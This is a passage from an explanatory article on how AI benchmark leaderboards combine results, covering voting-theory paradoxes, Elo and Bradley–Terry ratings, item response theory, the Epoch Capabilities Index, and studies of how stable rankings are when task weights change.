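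This argument doesn't work for a cardinal rule. With a mean, G might lift X above Z when its margins are large but fail to in another score matrix with the same orders and smaller margins. The arithmetic mean breaks the independence condition as worded here because it uses more than the order of two models on each task. But no change to a third model can affect the order of the other two, which is the part of the condition that matters most on a leaderboard.

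Maskin (2024), in *A Resolution of the Arrow Impossibility Theorem*, argues that the independence condition is unjustifiably strong and that an appropriately modified version removes the impossibility. There is a reasonable case for using other models as evidence, since the gap between A and B on a task is probably more meaningful when eight models finish between them than when none do. But a benchmark usually has the scores, which measure the gap directly. The places of other models are useful mainly when people don't trust the scale of the scores, and even then they depend on which models are in the pool.

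### Pairwise majority and its cycles

Gordienko and colleagues note in *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* that the pairwise majority result for two models depends only on the comparisons between them, so adding or removing other models can't change it. Flash and Maverick each win two of the long-context tasks and tie on the fifth, so they draw regardless of which other models are included.

But the results of separate pairwise comparisons may be inconsistent. In Zhang and Hardt's nine-task example, P beats Q by six tasks to three, Q beats R by seven to two, and R beats P by five to four. The long-context table has a milder inconsistency. Flash beats GPT-4.1 mini by three tasks to two, and GPT-4.1 mini beats Palmyra X5 by three to two, yet Flash and Palmyra X5 draw.

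In *Beyond Arrow*, Gordienko and colleagues show that the three models whose order on formal logic changed with the unit of time also form a majority cycle. Formal logic is one of the 57 subjects in MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exams that HELM includes. The voters are three metrics (accuracy, running time and answer length) rather than tasks, and shorter is better for the last two.

| Metric | Best | Middle | Worst |
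|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | GPT-4 (0.65) | Qwen1.5 (0.49) | GPT-3.5 (0.40) |
| Time in seconds | Qwen1.5 (0.32) | GPT-3.5 (0.41) | GPT-4 (0.49) |
| Length in bytes | GPT-3.5 (1.00) | GPT-4 (1.17) | Qwen1.5 (2.00) |

GPT-4 beats Qwen1.5 on accuracy and length, Qwen1.5 beats GPT-3.5 on accuracy and time, and GPT-3.5 beats GPT-4 on time and length. Any ranking of the three would therefore put at least one model below another that it beats on two of the three metrics.

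Gordienko and colleagues found at least one such cycle in 51 of the 57 subjects. Each subject had many chances to produce one, because the search tried all 20 sets of three metrics from a list of six, and three models can be chosen from 22 in 1,540 ways. Cycles are much rarer in any particular comparison. In a separate test with three metrics, majority voting gave a consistent ranking 98% of the time with three models and 80% of the time with nine.

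They also tested how often adding a model reorders the others under average rank. For each subject, they ranked the 15 most accurate models by average rank on accuracy, time and length, then added another model. At least two of the original models swapped places in 44 of the 57 subjects. In high school world history, adding Llama-2 dropped Claude 3 Opus from third place to fifth, behind Qwen1.5 and GPT-3.5. Llama-2 came last of the 16. It was the least accurate, but faster than Claude and slower than GPT-3.5.

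These counts don't show how often the same problems would occur in a suite that uses tasks as voters. Accuracy, speed and brevity conflict in a way that two knowledge tests rarely do. An average rank over three metrics also changes easily, since losing one place on one metric shifts it by a third of a place.

Repairing a cycle can make the order of two models depend again on which other models are in the pool. In the nine-task example, R ranks above P if they are the only two models, because R wins five tasks to four. Adding Q creates the cycle, and the Kemeny consensus becomes P, Q, R. P now ranks above R, although neither model has changed.

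### When the voters share enough structure

Gordienko and colleagues question Arrow's universality condition, which requires a rule to handle every possible combination of orders. They argue that a rule doesn't need to do this if real metrics produce only some of them, and they look for patterns that guarantee a consistent majority ranking.

The best-known pattern is single-peakedness, in which the models can be arranged along a line so that each voter has a favourite point and likes models less the further they are from it in either direction. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates this with three bears choosing the temperature of their porridge. One wants it hot, one wants it cold, and the third prefers warm, then hot, then cold. All three orders fit a line from cold to hot, and a majority prefers warm porridge to either alternative.

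This structure prevents cycles because, of any three options on the line, nobody ranks the middle one last. A majority cycle among three options can occur only if each is ranked last by somebody, as each model is in the formal logic table.

A benchmark can be single-peaked even if different models are best on different metrics. On the MMLU subject of human aging, a newer version of GPT-4 is best on accuracy, GPT-3.5 on time, and an older version of GPT-4 on length. The older GPT-4 is never last, so the rankings are single-peaked when the models are placed on a line with it in the middle. It beats each of the others on two of the three metrics, and GPT-3.5 also beats the newer GPT-4 on two.

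The economist Duncan Black proved in 1948 that pairwise majority always gives a consistent ranking if the orders are single-peaked and the number of voters is odd. Gordienko and colleagues tested how often HELM's MMLU results are single-peaked. They combined 83 sets of three to nine models with 42 sets of three to six metrics, for a total of 3,486 settings. All 57 subjects were single-peaked in 1,426 of them, or 41%.

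That result is of limited use, mainly because the condition holds most often where it is least needed. It held in 411 of the 415 settings that used only accuracy metrics, which were four similar checks of whether an answer was correct. But it held in only 1,015 of the 3,071 settings that included time or length, where a designer has a conflict to resolve.

Black's guarantee also needs an odd number of voters (here, metrics). In the paper, 975 of the 1,426 settings had three or five metrics. The other 451 had four or six, so majority voting could still produce ties that don't fit into a single ranking.

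Single-peakedness also becomes rarer as the pool grows. With three metrics, it held for 93% of individual results when there were three models, 59% when there were five and 23% when there were nine. Most public leaderboards have many more than nine models. Adding a model can't change any existing head-to-head result, but it can remove the structure that made a consistent ranking possible. The counts also depend on how ties are broken. The researchers broke them alphabetically, and 1,426 settings passed. With the alphabet reversed, 1,342 passed, and 1,208 passed both ways.

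The condition was even rarer in two collections of tests for older machine-learning methods. It held on 7 of 63 data sets in PMLB and on none of 80 in OpenML.

But majority voting can work without it. On OpenML, 40 of the 80 data sets gave a complete majority ranking anyway, and on another 21 one method beat all the others. Gordienko and colleagues therefore suggest a fallback for cases where none of their structural conditions holds:

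1. Check whether the majority results form a consistent ranking, and publish it if they do.
2. If they don't, check whether one model beats every other.
3. If none does, report the smallest group whose members all beat every model outside it, and choose among them by the application's priorities.

On OpenML, the third step produced a shortlist smaller than the full list for 18 of the remaining 19 data sets. A winner or a shortlist is enough for someone choosing a model. It works less well for a public leaderboard, because readers expect a place for every model, and a cycle halfway down the table can prevent that.

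### What fixed scores require

Ranking by mean score avoids cycles and keeps a new model from reordering the others, because each model has its own score and numbers always form a consistent order. HELM moved to mean scores partly for this reason. But using score differences isn't enough to avoid Arrow's theorem. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the economist Amartya Sen found that the strengths of people's preferences must also be comparable from one person to another. For a benchmark, this means that score differences must be comparable across tasks.

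Suppose a designer treats each task's unit and zero as arbitrary, as they are for temperature. Converting one task's scores to a new scale must then leave the ranking unchanged. If model X scores 99 on a task and model Y scores 97, multiplying by 20 and subtracting 1,920 turns these scores into 60 and 20. Such a conversion can turn any lead into any other lead, so only the order of X and Y carries information, not the size of the gap between them.

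A third model's score would help show whether the gap between X and Y is large for that task, but independence rules out using it. A rule that satisfies independence and gives the same ranking whatever units each task uses is therefore ordinal, and Arrow's theorem applies to it.

Rescaling each task between the best and worst scores in the pool gives up independence, so the order of two models can depend on which others are included. With all eleven long-context models in the pool, Maverick leads Flash by 0.690 to 0.689 after rescaling. With only the top five, Flash leads by 0.276 to 0.230. Adding the six weaker models therefore favours Maverick under both rules, breaking a tie in average rank and reversing the order after rescaling.

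Scoring against fixed references from outside the pool, such as chance and full marks, preserves independence, so adding a model does not reorder the others. However, the designer has to justify treating the distance between the lower and upper references as worth the same on every task. If that judgment is poor, one task can dominate the total, and Zhang and Hardt liken such a task to a dictator.

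The geometric mean can combine tasks scored in different units, and adding a model doesn't change how it ranks the others. It avoids the impossibility result by treating each task's zero as a true zero, so scores of 99 and 97 can't be converted into 60 and 20. The benchmark designer must therefore be sure that each zero is in the right place.

Using grades can also avoid the problem. If an odd number of voters all use the same grades, such as poor, acceptable and good, ranking the options by their median grade meets versions of Arrow's conditions adapted to grades. The steps between grades need not be equal. A benchmark could grade every model on every task and rank the models by median grade, and adding a model would not change the others' grades. But "acceptable" would have to mean the same thing for translation as for mathematics. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that if voters'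 thresholds for each grade may differ widely, grades hold no more information than rankings, and an impossibility result closely related to Arrow's applies.

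## Ratings computed from pairwise comparisons and pass–fail results

When each model has a fixed score, adding a new model can't reorder the others, but people's votes between two answers don't include scores. A rating system computes scores from many such votes, and the gap between two models' scores depends on how often one beats the other. A model that wins 90% of its comparisons with a rival is rated far above it, and one that wins 51% is rated slightly above it.

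### From win rates to ratings

The best-known rating system takes its name from Arpad Elo, a physicist who devised it for chess. The chance that model A beats model B depends only on the difference between their ratings, R_A and R_B:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−(R_A − R_B) / 400))

With a 100-point lead, A should win 64% of the time, since 1 / (1 + 10^(−0.25)) = 1 / 1.562 = 0.64. With a 20-point lead, A should win about 53% of the time (1 / 1.891).

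| Rating gap | Expected win rate of the higher-rated model |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
| 20 | 53% |
| 100 | 64% |
| 200 | 76% |
| 400 | 91% |

The Bradley–Terry model, published in 1952, is the same rule in another form. Each competitor has a positive strength s, and A beats B with probability s_A / (s_A + s_B). Strengths of 16 and 9 give 16/25, which is again 64%. Setting each rating to 400 × log₁₀(s) turns this formula into Elo's.

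Running the formula backwards gives a rating gap from results:

gap = 400 × log₁₀(wins / losses)

If A wins 64 votes out of 100 against B, the gap is 100 points.

Rating gaps must add up. If A leads B by 100 points and B leads C by 100, A leads C by 200 and should beat it 76% of the time. Suppose A beats B and B beats C 64% of the time, as a 100-point gap predicts, but A beats C only 70% of the time. No set of ratings fits all three results. The usual method chooses the ratings that make the recorded votes most probable, which also makes each model's predicted number of wins equal its actual number. If each pair has the same number of votes, this puts A 83 points above B and B 83 above C. These ratings predict that A beats B and B beats C 62% of the time, and that A beats C 72% of the time.

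Chess federations update ratings after every game. The winner takes points from the loser, and takes more if the win was unexpected. This suits players who improve or decline, but the same games in a different order would give different ratings. An AI model normally stays the same after its release, so a leaderboard can compute ratings from all the votes at once and ignore their order.

### What the size of a gap means

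Adding 1,000 points to every rating does not change any prediction, so the zero is arbitrary and ratios between ratings are meaningless. A rating of 1,400 does not mean a model is twice as good as one rated 700. Ratings form an interval scale in Stevens's sense.

A rating gap measures how reliably people prefer one model, which can be very different from how much better its answers are. Suppose two models are equally accurate, but one writes slightly more clearly and 90% of voters notice. That model leads by 382 points. Now suppose two models write equally well, but one makes a dangerous mistake in every tenth answer. If voters always catch the mistake and split evenly on the rest, the safer model wins 55% of the votes and leads by only 35 points. A user choosing a medical assistant would care far more about the dangerous mistakes than about the slightly clearer writing.

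A rating also adjusts for the strength of the opposition, which a mean win rate does not. A model that wins 60% of its votes against rivals rated 1,400 gets a rating of about 1,470, higher than the rating of about 1,347 for a model that wins 70% against rivals rated 1,200. If every pair of models meets equally often, Bradley–Terry ratings rank the models in the same order as mean win rate.

### Votes, intervals and shared places on the Arena

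Arena, formerly Chatbot Arena and then LMArena, fits Bradley–Terry ratings to its visitors' votes and shifts them to a convenient range. LMArena's *Leaderboard Overview* listed these models near the top for text in October 2025. Newer models have since replaced them, but the listing still shows how Arena assigns places.

| Model | Rating | Votes | Place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1,451 | 54,137 | 1 |
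| Claude Opus 4.1 (thinking) | 1,446 | 21,340 | 1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (thinking) | 1,445 | 6,312 | 1 |
| GPT-4.5 preview | 1,441 | 14,644 | 1 |
| ChatGPT-4o | 1,440 | 40,052 | 2 |
| Qwen3-Max preview | 1,434 | 18,121 | 3 |

Four models share first place because each rating is an estimate with a confidence interval. A model's place on the site is one plus the number of rivals whose intervals lie entirely above its own. Intervals narrow with more votes. Against evenly matched rivals, the 95% interval extends roughly 680 divided by the square root of the number of votes on either side of the rating, which is about 9 points for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 3 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The intervals are a little wider than this because the rivals' ratings are uncertain too.

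GPT-4.5 shares first place, while ChatGPT-4o, one point lower, is second. ChatGPT-4o had almost three times as many votes, so its confidence interval was narrow enough to fall below Gemini's.

The differences at the top were also small in practice. Qwen3-Max, in tenth place, was 17 points behind Gemini, so Gemini should have beaten it in about 52 votes out of 100.

Intervals can also show that a lead is real. In Artificial Analysis's AA-3D test, people compare interactive 3D scenes built by models. EconoTimes' *Claude Fable 5.2 Tops 3D Scene Benchmark With 1,271 Elo* (2026) gives Fable a 95% interval of 1,246 to 1,297, entirely above Claude Sonnet 5.5's interval of 1,176 to 1,232. The 67-point gap between their ratings predicts that Fable's scene would win about 60% of the time. A week later GPT-6.2 Astra took the lead with 1,318, which predicts a win rate of about 57% against Fable.

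### Three models that beat each other in a circle

The formula assumes that one number per model is enough to predict every matchup. Suppose A beats B 60% of the time, B beats C 60% of the time, and C beats A 60% of the time. If each pair gets the same number of votes, each model wins half of its votes, so all three receive equal ratings. The ratings predict 50% for every pair, which is off by ten percentage points each time. More votes would narrow the intervals around the ratings but would not improve the predictions.

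If the pairs are not compared equally often, the ratings become misleading as well as uninformative. Suppose A against B gets 1,000 votes, B against C gets 1,000, and A against C gets only 100. The fit puts A 53 points above B and C 53 points below B. A's lead of about 105 points over C predicts that A wins 65% of their comparisons, although it loses 60% of them. B would have ranked first if A and B had been the pair with few votes, and C would have ranked first if that pair had been B and C.

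A different schedule of comparisons can change the ratings by more than chance only when the one-number assumption fails. A balanced schedule compares every pair equally often, but the ratings still depend on which models are in the pool. In Zhang and Hardt's nine-task example, P and Q tie on wins until S joins the pool and Q moves ahead. Bradley–Terry ratings fitted to those wins would change in the same way.

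The assumption can fail because models are good at different things. Suppose model X wins 70% of the votes against model Y on programming prompts and 45% on all other prompts. If 20% of the prompts are about programming, X wins exactly half the votes and the two models have equal ratings. If that share rises to 40%, X wins 55% of the votes and leads by 35 rating points, although neither model has changed. An overall rating on a voting site therefore weights each skill by how often visitors ask for it.

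In the October 2025 listing, Gemini 2.5 Pro led GPT-5 by 14 points for text, but GPT-5 led Gemini by 74 points on LMArena's separate leaderboard for building web pages. (The two leaderboards have separate zeros, so only gaps within each one are meaningful.) A single number describes OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b badly, because the model was 66th for text overall but ranged from 13th to 92nd on seven narrower rankings of text models. A single number works well for one version of Claude Opus 4.1, which was first on all eight.

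### Questions as opponents: item response theory

A pass–fail result is also a comparison, with a question in place of the rival model. The model wins if it answers correctly. Item response theory, which Columbia Public Health's *Item Response Theory* describes as a family of mathematical models linking unobservable traits to observed performance, gives every test-taker and every question a place on one scale. A common version adds a slope, a, to the test theorists' formula from the first section:

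P(right answer) = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

A model has a 50% chance of answering a question correctly when its ability θ equals the question's difficulty b. The slope sets how sharply the question separates weak models from strong ones. A model one unit above a question's difficulty answers it correctly 73% of the time if the slope is 1 and 95% of the time if the slope is 3.

Taking log-odds again turns the curve into a straight line:

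log-odds = a(θ − b)

This allows a designer to compare models that took different tests, for example when model A took only an easy test, model C took only a hard one, and model B took both.

| Model | Easy test | Hard test | Mean of available scores | Fitted ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | not taken | 90% | 0.81 |
| B | 80% | 30% | 55% | 0 |
| C | not taken | 60% | 60% | 1.25 |

Assume that every slope is 1 and set B's ability to 0, since the zero is arbitrary.

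1. B's 80% on the easy test has log-odds of 1.39, so the easy test's difficulty is −1.39.
2. B's 30% on the hard test has log-odds of −0.85, so the hard test's difficulty is 0.85.
3. A's 90% has log-odds of 2.20. Adding the easy test's difficulty gives an ability of 0.81.
4. C's 60% has log-odds of 0.41. Adding the hard test's difficulty gives an ability of 1.25.

C ranks first, although A's average score is 30 points higher. The fitted model also predicts the missing scores: about 49% for A on the hard test and about 93% for C on the easy one.

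The comparison of A and C depends on B. If B had scored 40% on the hard test instead of 30%, the test would have been rated easier, C's ability would have been 0.81, and A and C would have tied. If B had scored 30% but the hard test had a slope of 2, C's ability would have been 0.63 and A would have led. The slope cannot be estimated from one linking model, because fitting a line takes at least two points. A reliable link needs several models of different abilities that have taken both tests.

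Test theorists call the property that makes such links possible invariance. According to the manual for Stata, a statistics program, invariance means that when the formula fits exactly, people's estimated traits should be the same whichever questions they answered, apart from sampling error. This condition is hard to meet for AI models because a model trained heavily on programming will look more capable on a programming test than on a law test of the same nominal difficulty, so its estimated ability will depend on which tests it took.

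### Weights that come from the data

When all the models answer the same questions and the slopes are equal, the abilities fitted by item response theory rank the models by their number of right answers. Mean accuracy gives the same ranking if the tasks have equally many questions. With unequal slopes, the ranking depends on right answers weighted by slope.

In the two-task example from the first section, with 100 questions per task, model X answers 99 and 50 correctly and model Y answers 97 and 54. If all questions within a task have the same difficulty and slope, X has a higher fitted ability only if the first task's slope is more than twice the second's. Otherwise Y leads, as it does on mean accuracy. Mean log-odds put X first because it gave full weight to the gap between 99% and 97%, a difference of two questions.

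Item response theory uses weights estimated from the results instead of weights chosen by a designer. It is a cardinal rule, and its weights depend on which models took the tests, because the slopes and difficulties are estimated from those models' results.

A question also gives very little information about models far above or below its difficulty. The precision from one question is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the chance of a right answer. This is 0.25 at 50% and about 0.01 at 99%, so estimating a model's ability equally well takes about 25 times as many questions when it gets 99% right as when it gets 50% right. *A benchmark is a sensor*, a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that 1,000 questions of similar difficulty measure a narrow range of ability precisely, while 1,000 questions of very different difficulty cover a wide range with a lot of noise.

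### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, uses this approach to put old and new models on one scale. Benchmarks tend to become too easy within one to three years, so few can compare a model from 2023 with one from 2026. In June 2026 the Epoch Capabilities Index linked 41 benchmarks through models that had taken more than one of them.

The index treats a whole benchmark roughly as item response theory treats a question. Each benchmark has a logistic curve, with its own difficulty and slope, that gives the expected score of a model with any given index value. Epoch fits the curves and the models' index values together, estimating each benchmark's difficulty from overlapping results instead of setting it by hand. Models gain more from doing well on harder benchmarks.

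The same index value can correspond to different scores on different benchmarks. GPT-5 mini, run at its medium setting, had an index value of 142 and scored 78% on a mock version of a school mathematics competition, but 19% on FrontierMath, a much harder mathematics benchmark. GPT-5 nano, with an index value of 138.8, scored 8% on FrontierMath.

The scale is arbitrary, so Epoch AI fixes it by assigning 130 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 150 to GPT-5. A ten-point gap should in theory be equally impressive anywhere on the scale, but only if the logistic curve is the right shape, which the data can support but cannot guarantee. Epoch AI adds that equal steps on the index may not be equal steps in anything else people care about. When the index launched, five points corresponded to roughly a doubling of the length of task that models could complete in tests by the evaluator METR.

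To limit the effect of missing results, Epoch gives a model a value only if it has at least four benchmark results. Developers may publish only their best scores, so Epoch also includes its own tests and independent leaderboards, which report results whether they are good or bad. It excludes Elo-style benchmarks because every benchmark must have scores between 0 and 1.

Because Epoch fits all the results together, new results can shift the values of models whose own data have not changed. The values are also quite uncertain. In the September 2026 data, Epoch AI put Claude Fable 5 at 162.5, with a 90% interval of 159.3 to 165.8, and GPT-5.5 Pro at 161.7, with an interval of 159.0 to 164.9. Fable 5's interval was 6.4 points wide, or more than five months of progress at the 14 points a year that Epoch measured for the leading models. The two anchor models have no intervals because their values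 are fixed by definition.

A single ability value, like a single Arena rating, also hides differences between fields. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that GPT-6 Astra topped the index with 166, two points ahead of Claude Fable 5.1. On the software engineering benchmarks alone, Fable 5.1 led by 167 to 164. Astra's mathematics value was 170, meaning that its mathematics results were what Epoch would expect from a model with a general value of 170.

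### Two indexes in November 2026

Two prominent indexes ranked the strongest public models differently in November 2026. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) placed GPT-6.2 Astra second to Claude Fable 5.2, while the two were roughly tied at the top of Epoch's index. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) also tried both models on tasks from Epoch's own work, and neither met Epoch's standard for employees.

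The disagreement between the indexes is smaller than it sounds. O'Shei (2026) reported in *Fable 5.2 tops the benchmark but runs at batch speed* that Fable 5.2 scored 65 on the Artificial Analysis index. Astra scored about 62, five points above GPT-6 Astra, which tied another model at 57. An earlier pair of OpenAI models gives a rough conversion between the indexes. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) put GPT-6 Astra six points above GPT-5.6 Sol, and Epoch put it four points above. At that rate, Fable's three-point lead would be about two points on Epoch's scale, well within the uncertainty that Epoch reported for leading models. One pair of models is thin evidence, and Artificial Analysis has since revised its index, but a ranking with a clear second place and a rough tie could both describe the same small gap.

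Some of the remaining difference may come from the method. Artificial Analysis uses a weighted average, so a gain from 20% to 21% on a test counts the same as a gain from 90% to 91%. Epoch's curves treat a point near full marks as a larger gain in ability than a point in the middle, although they also treat results near full marks as weak evidence. The Artificial Analysis index also includes the Elo rating from AA-Briefcase, which Artificial Analysis (2026) grades partly by comparing answers in pairs, while Epoch leaves such ratings out.

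The choice of tests probably matters at least as much. On the Artificial Analysis index, Astra led on Terminal-Bench-Science, which has a weight of 15%, and came second to Fable on the physics problems, the expert exam questions and the accuracy part of the factual-knowledge test, which together have a weight of 30%. None of the index's nine evaluations is devoted to mathematics, whereas Epoch's general index includes the benchmarks behind its mathematics index, where the earlier GPT-6 Astra set a record.

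The September comparison fits this explanation. Artificial Analysis had GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1 tied, while Epoch had Astra two points ahead. In both months, the OpenAI model did slightly better against its Anthropic rival on Epoch's index than on Artificial Analysis's. Two cases could be a coincidence, particularly with gaps this small.

Lee's figures give a cleaner measure of how the choice of tests affects rankings, because Epoch used the same method throughout. GPT-6 Astra led Fable 5.1 by two points across all the benchmarks but trailed it by three on software engineering. That five-point swing is larger than the disagreement between the two indexes in November.

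Properly separating the effect of the tests from the effect of the scoring method would require applying both methods to the same scores. Epoch has published the code for its index, so a researcher could run it on the Artificial Analysis results and then average Epoch's benchmarks with fixed weights. If Fable led under both methods on Artificial Analysis's tests and under neither on Epoch's, the tests would explain the disagreement. The researcher would first have to drop AA-Briefcase or replace its Elo rating with a pass rate, and decide how to handle benchmarks that lack results for one of the models.

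## Varied tasks against stable rankings

A suite that covers several skills is likely to contain tasks that rank the models differently, as Epoch's software engineering benchmarks and its full index did. In 2024, Zhang and Hardt studied whether suites with larger differences between tasks have less stable rankings. They measured the diversity and sensitivity of 18 existing suites. Diversity is how much the order of the models varies from task to task, and sensitivity is how far a change that ought to be irrelevant can move the final ranking.

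### Diversity

To find a suite's diversity, add up each model's places over all the tasks. If the tasks agree, the totals are far apart, because one model collects all the first places and another all the last places. If the tasks disagree, the totals bunch together. Kendall's coefficient of concordance measures this spread on a scale from 0 to 1, and diversity is one minus the coefficient:

diversity = 1 − 12Σ / (n²(m³ − m))

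Here n is the number of tasks and m is the number of models. Σ is the sum over all models of the squared difference between each model's total and the average total.

In the invented matrix of four models and five tasks, the places of models A, B, C and D total 10, 9, 12 and 19 respectively. The average total is 12.5, so Σ is 61 and the diversity is 1 − 732/1,500, or 0.51. If the models finished in the same order on all five tasks, the totals would be 5, 10, 15 and 20, and the diversity would be 0.

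Diversity is hard to compare between suites because it depends on the number of tasks. If n tasks ranked the models at random, their average diversity would be 1 − 1/n, which is 0.67 for three tasks and 0.99 for a hundred. The average rank correlation between two tasks is (n × (1 − diversity) − 1) / (n − 1). For any number of tasks, it averages 0 for random rankings and is 1 for identical ones. For the invented matrix it is 0.36.

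### Label noise as a change of weights

For suites that rank models by mean score, Zhang and Hardt use label noise as the irrelevant change, replacing the correct answers to some questions with random ones. All models then score at the same chance level on those questions, so the gaps between them on the task shrink, but their order stays the same apart from luck.

Suppose a share α of a task's labels stays correct, and models score p on the questions with random labels. A model that used to score s on the task can now expect

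α × s + (1 − α) × p

The second term is the same for every model, so it can't affect the ranking. Adding up the remaining term, α × s, over the tasks gives a sum weighted by each task's α. Label noise therefore lowers a task's weight, just as normalising with a wider reference range does.

In the invented matrix, model C has the highest mean because of a 33-point lead on Task 3. The table shows the result of randomising three-quarters of that task's labels, assuming four options per question and p = 25.

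| Model | Task 3 | Mean | Task 3 with noise | Mean with noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 52 | 68.8 | 31.75 | 64.75 |
| B | 51 | 70.0 | 31.5 | 66.1 |
| C | 85 | 75.0 | 40 | 66.0 |
| D | 40 | 59.4 | 28.75 | 57.15 |

B overtakes C, although every model keeps its place on every task.

Sensitivity is the largest change in model rankings that a computer search can find by reweighting the tasks. The search adjusts the weights step by step to reorder as many models as possible. Zhang and Hardt report the change both as the share of model pairs that swap order and as the largest change in any one model's rank, divided by the largest change possible. In most cases the search must leave at least 1% of each task's labels intact, so it can give one task up to a hundred times the weight of another.

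### Adding weaker models

For suites that rank by mean win rate, the irrelevant change is adding models. The search first ranks only the top fifth of the leaderboard, then adds the lower-ranked models that reorder that group most. A rule that met the independence condition in Arrow's theorem would have a sensitivity of 0.

The study tests cardinal rules with label noise and ordinal rules by adding models. Adding models never reorders a ranking by mean score, and label noise changes win rates only when it happens to swap two models on a task. A sensitivity of 0.4 therefore means something different for a cardinal suite than for an ordinal one, so the study can't establish which kind of rule is more stable.

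### Results for 18 suites

The seven cardinal suites were GLUE, SuperGLUE, MMLU, BIG-Bench Hard (difficult reasoning tasks), VTAB (image recognition), the first version of Hugging Face's Open LLM Leaderboard, and MTEB, which used averages at the time. The eleven ordinal suites were BigCode for programming, three from HELM, and seven from HEIM, which tests image generators. The models in these suites are long out of date.

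The study also included artificial suites as reference points. Constant was one task copied 100 times, and Random was 100 tasks with random scores.

More diverse suites were more sensitive. For cardinal suites, the correlation between diversity and sensitivity was 0.96 when sensitivity was measured as the share of pairs that swapped, and 0.77 when it was measured as the largest move. For ordinal suites, the correlations were 0.61 and 0.50. The table gives the published figures for three cardinal suites, with diversity also shown as the average correlation between tasks and the largest move converted into places.

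| Suite | Tasks | Models | Diversity | Average correlation between tasks | Pairs swapped | Largest move |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open LLM Leaderboard | 6 | 100 | 0.82 | 0.02 | 54% | 85 places |
| GLUE | 9 | 87 | 0.16 | 0.82 | 11% | 62 places |
| SuperGLUE | 8 | 28 | 0.13 | 0.85 | 12% | 9 places |

On GLUE, one model could move 62 places even though 89% of model pairs kept their order. A leaderboard can be stable overall and still misplace a model with very uneven scores.

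The rankings of models on the Open LLM Leaderboard's six tasks agreed almost as little as random rankings would. Zhang and Hardt attribute this to the mix of tasks and to the leaderboard's loose entry requirements. Their decision to keep only the top 100 of thousands of models probably contributed too. Among models with similarly high averages, one that scores higher on some tasks must score lower on others, which reduces the correlation between tasks within that group.

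As a check, the researchers split ImageNet, an image-recognition test, into 20 random parts and treated each part as a task. This suite should behave like a single test, and it did. Only Constant was less sensitive, so the search doesn't find large changes in every suite.

These results call for some caution. Constant and Random are at opposite ends of the plots, so they raise the correlations if the calculation includes them. The researchers used estimates to fill in missing scores in the ordinal suites. The search can also miss the worst case, so the sensitivities are lower bounds.

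Some of the ordinal results are also less dramatic than they sound. In over half of the ordinal suites, a model could move at least half the possible distance. In the seven HEIM suites, half the possible distance is only two places, because each suite has 26 models and the top fifth is five models.

### Worst cases and ordinary changes

The worst case sets a limit on how unstable a ranking can be, but it doesn't show how unstable the ranking is in practice, because no designer chooses weights to disrupt it as much as possible.

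Zhang and Hardt partly answer this by repeating the search with less noise. When every task kept at least 10% of its labels, the largest move on the real suites was still 18% to 71% of the possible distance. When every task kept at least half, so that no task could have more than twice the weight of another, the search could still move one model on the Open LLM Leaderboard about 45 places and swap 13% of model pairs. Designers often choose weights that differ by more than a factor of two. In Artificial Analysis's current index, the heaviest evaluations count three times as much as the lightest.

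Later studies have tried changes that a benchmark designer might actually make. *ReLE* (Fang, Li et al., 2026) tested 304 models on Chinese-language tasks and ranked them with three sets of weights, for general, professional and reasoning use. The largest shift in a model's rank between these rankings was 11.4 places, compared with about 5 on older benchmarks. Fang, Li and colleagues conclude that modern models are specialised rather than generally better or worse. The comparison is weak evidence for this, because the size of a shift also depends on how many models are ranked and how close their scores are, and 11.4 places is under 4% of *ReLE*'s table.

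Rankings on two narrower benchmarks were more stable. *NFTBench* (2026) tests AI agents on work with NFTs, the digital tokens that record who owns an item. Its top three of 15 models were the same under three sets of weights, and Claude Haiku 5.5 moved furthest, from fourth to sixth. Removing any one of its 41 task groups moved no model more than two places, and only one removal changed the winner. *DashArena* (2026) compares eight models on building interactive data dashboards. Average win rates and Bradley–Terry ratings ranked the models in the same order, and dropping any one topic swapped at most two of the 28 pairs of models.

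These results are compatible with the trade-off, since rankings from tasks on a single subject should agree more. They also suggest that designers concerned about stability should test the weightings users might reasonably want, as well as the worst case.

### Whether disagreement is a fault

A ranking may change with the task weights because models have different strengths. If one model is better at law and another at programming, a lawyer and a programmer should choose differently, and a suite whose tasks all ranked the models the same way would be no more useful than one task. Zhang and Hardt also treat task diversity as desirable, but they claim that it makes a single ranking less stable.

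Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2025), in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, give a reason to doubt that most disagreement between benchmarks reflects differences in the models' real strengths. Some models have seen more material resembling a given test during training. To even this out, they gave 61 models the same extra training for each of 24 benchmarks before testing them. With this training, the average share of model pairs that two benchmarks ranked in opposite orders fell from about 24% to about 12%, and agreement improved for 274 of the 276 pairs of benchmarks.

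They also argue that users can't rely on just picking the benchmark closest to their own work. Even benchmarks for the same skill gave conflicting rankings, no benchmark matches an application exactly, and companies often adapt a model before using it.

The experiment was limited to models with at most 14 billion parameters, which are small by current standards. Some companies make it hard for outsiders to retrain their models, and many benchmarks no longer come with training data. Scores after extra training reflect a model's potential, whereas someone who will use the model unchanged needs to know how it performs now. Zhang and colleagues therefore recommend reporting both.

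If one general ability explained nearly all the differences between models, a ranking would hide little real disagreement. Researchers test this with principal component analysis, which finds the combination of benchmark scores that accounts for the most variation between models. In *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (2024), one combination explained nearly 80% of the variation among 77 open models. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026) reports 95% for 10 models on 23 cybersecurity tasks. The equal training in the 2025 experiment raised the share explained by one combination from 70% to 86%.

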